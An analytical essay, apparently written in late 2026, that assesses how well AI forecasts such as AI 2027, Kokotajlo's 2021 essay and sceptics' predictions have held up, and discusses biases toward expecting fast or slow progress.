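The writers chose to be specific knowing that, as Lifland told AXRP, vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones give people something to disagree with. The team also wanted to reach a wide audience, and a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. Another reason, which Kokotajlo gives in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), is that writing out every step can reveal plot holes in an idea, or show that something the writer had dismissed makes sense.

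A story that takes a long time to write can also be published with dates its writers no longer expect. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. By then Kokotajlo's median had moved a year later, but changing the date would have meant rewriting much of the story. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admitted that the team kept 2027, still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, partly because it "would be annoying to change".

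People who expect fast progress also have more reason to spend a year writing a scenario. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect fast progress and 80 expect slow progress. If 10 of the first group and 4 of the second write scenarios, readers will find more than twice as many fast scenarios as slow ones, even though most researchers expect slow progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write such scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. They think dated scenarios make sense only to people who already accept the superintelligence worldview, because people and institutions could still choose very different futures. Their position is consistent, but it leaves the public with few detailed accounts of what slow diffusion would be like.

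### Biases towards slow progress

Other biases make fast progress seem less likely than it is. Kokotajlo told Collier that many economists dismiss growth above 10% a year because it has never happened, and that the same reasoning would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. Collier replied that at almost any time in history, people would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution. Both are right, because someone who predicts no great change every decade will almost always be correct but will miss the one decade when the forecast matters most.

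This caution appears to have affected AI forecasts. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in 2040. One revision doesn't prove a bias, since forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own forecasts to later dates during 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026.

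Stories of gradual change are also hard to check because they contain few dated claims. A reader can see that *AI 2027* predicted the wrong score for a particular test in mid-2025. Readers would find it much harder to agree on what would refute the claim that 2027 will look like 2025, since one might look at offices and another at how programmers work. Stories of fast progress can therefore seem more error-prone because they make more claims that can be checked.

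### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the story. At that pace, a change the story expects in six months would take about nine.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
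| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the pace to adjust the rest of the story. Its takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, it would begin after

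21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which is late 2027, and it would end in mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates became mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The result depends on how the writers scored their own predictions. They averaged the scores by category, which gave 58–66%, lower than the 75% they would have got by averaging all the individual predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that the second method would have given too much weight to computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions. Their score for METR's time horizons is more debatable. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their model, but only 66% as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error. They disclosed both numbers. Which one is fairer depends on whether the forecast is judged by what readers were told (66%) or by the reasoning behind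 it (104%).

They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* then gave a range of 70–90%, but it had also removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change in the list. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They wonder whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago. They may be right, but people are more likely to question a measure when they score badly on it.

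State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) shows one way to limit this problem. Its writers also grade themselves, but they never edit a prediction after publication, and they give a reason for every verdict. For 2025 they recorded two hits, five partial successes and three misses, a success rate of 20% to 70%, depending on how much a partial success counts.

The most serious dispute about *AI 2027*'s grades concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that this measure, which may be the most important part of the forecast, scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. As an invented example, if the speed-up rises from 1.2 to 1.4 in the story and from 1.0 to 1.2 in reality, the increase is the same size, but reality has only reached the story's starting point.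 The low score therefore means that *AI 2027* overestimated the speed-up in 2025, not that progress was 17% as fast as predicted.

Even a perfect score for 2025 would be weak evidence for the story's later and more surprising events, since the two views hardly differ until strong AGI arrives. Lifland expects some useful evidence before then, though it will need careful interpretation. The findings at Anthropic that moved the group's forecast into 2027 in November are more relevant to the later part of the story than any of the 2025 grades.

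### Benchmarks and revenue

Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people forecast benchmark scores, revenue and other measures. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected a score of 88% on the coding test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. AI companies' combined revenue, however, was about twice what respondents expected. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence also reports being too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

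Results from 2025 suggest that capability doesn't always advance faster than adoption. Scores on some tests rose more slowly than forecasters expected, while customers paid for AI much sooner than forecast. But revenue doesn't show how much those customers reorganised their work.

Another forecast of fast progress has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's major predictions, three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong.

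### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an essay he wrote before ChatGPT existed. He observes that most writers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality moves forwards. He therefore begins with a history of 2022, takes it as given, and continues to 2023 and beyond.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions.

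| Year | Right | Unclear or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which is to be expected because each year's predictions build on the previous year's. The evaluator graded the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several grades after hearing from Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland. The exact totals therefore deserve little weight, but the essay clearly did well for something written in 2021.

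Kokotajlo's forecast did best on technology. He expected developers in 2025 to focus less on making models larger and more on letting them work longer before answering. He also predicted useful AI assistants in 2026. His main failure was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would divide Americans into separate internets. He told Collier that he had probably been wrong about this, but that the effect of propaganda is hard to know because the people who run the campaigns don't publish their results.

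His errors about society went in both directions. He was too early on propaganda and on new chip factories, which he expected to relieve the chip shortage by 2024. But he expected only hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he now puts the real number in the billions.

One good forecast may also be partly luck. If 100 people had written such essays and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by accident, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded, and people would now remember that essay. With ten writers, the chance of at least one success would be only 40%. Kokotajlo says few people write complete stories of the future, which makes luck a weaker explanation. He also thinks *AI 2027* may be harder to get right than the earlier essay, because it covers more technological change even though it looks fewer years ahead.

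### Predictions from the other side

One of the best results for the diffusion-first view is the failure of a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton. According to Prospect, Hinton said about nine years earlier that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them. By 2025, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet it had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

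People who expected slow progress have also made mistakes, mostly about capability. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of an influential forecasting model by Cotra. Cotra assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold one. The 30% estimate relied mainly on progress at an image-recognition task where researchers had already made the easy gains.

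Some sceptical predictions are specific enough to check.

| Prediction | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents that truly advance AI research are unlikely by the end of 2025 | Marcus | Correct |
| Agents for AI research will remain little more than demonstrations for years | Marcus | Wrong for coding work |
| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting | Narayanan and Kapoor | Correct so far |
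| By the end of 2027, AI won't substantially speed up software projects | *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) | Open |
| By the end of 2027, AI won't have taken many jobs outside a few fields | *My AI Predictions for 2027* | Open |

Marcus was right about the first date but wrong about what would follow. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite Anthropic's report that its coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction, about persuasion, looks weaker now that AI has beaten elite debaters, although nobody has tested the prediction exactly as they worded it.

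The predictions for 2027 may separate the two sides less clearly than they seem to. In a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lifland agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, because he had regarded *AI 2027* as an unusually fast case. If the list is right, the dates in *AI 2027* will be wrong, but Lifland's own forecast at the time will have been mostly right.

A prediction about working hours would be a better test of the diffusion-first view. AI assisted 6.3% of American working hours in spring 2026, and if the share keeps rising at the recent rate, it will reach about 9% by spring 2028. Someone who expects slow diffusion could predict that the share will be below 12% that spring, however good the models become. A share of 25% would be strong evidence that better models had removed barriers to adoption.
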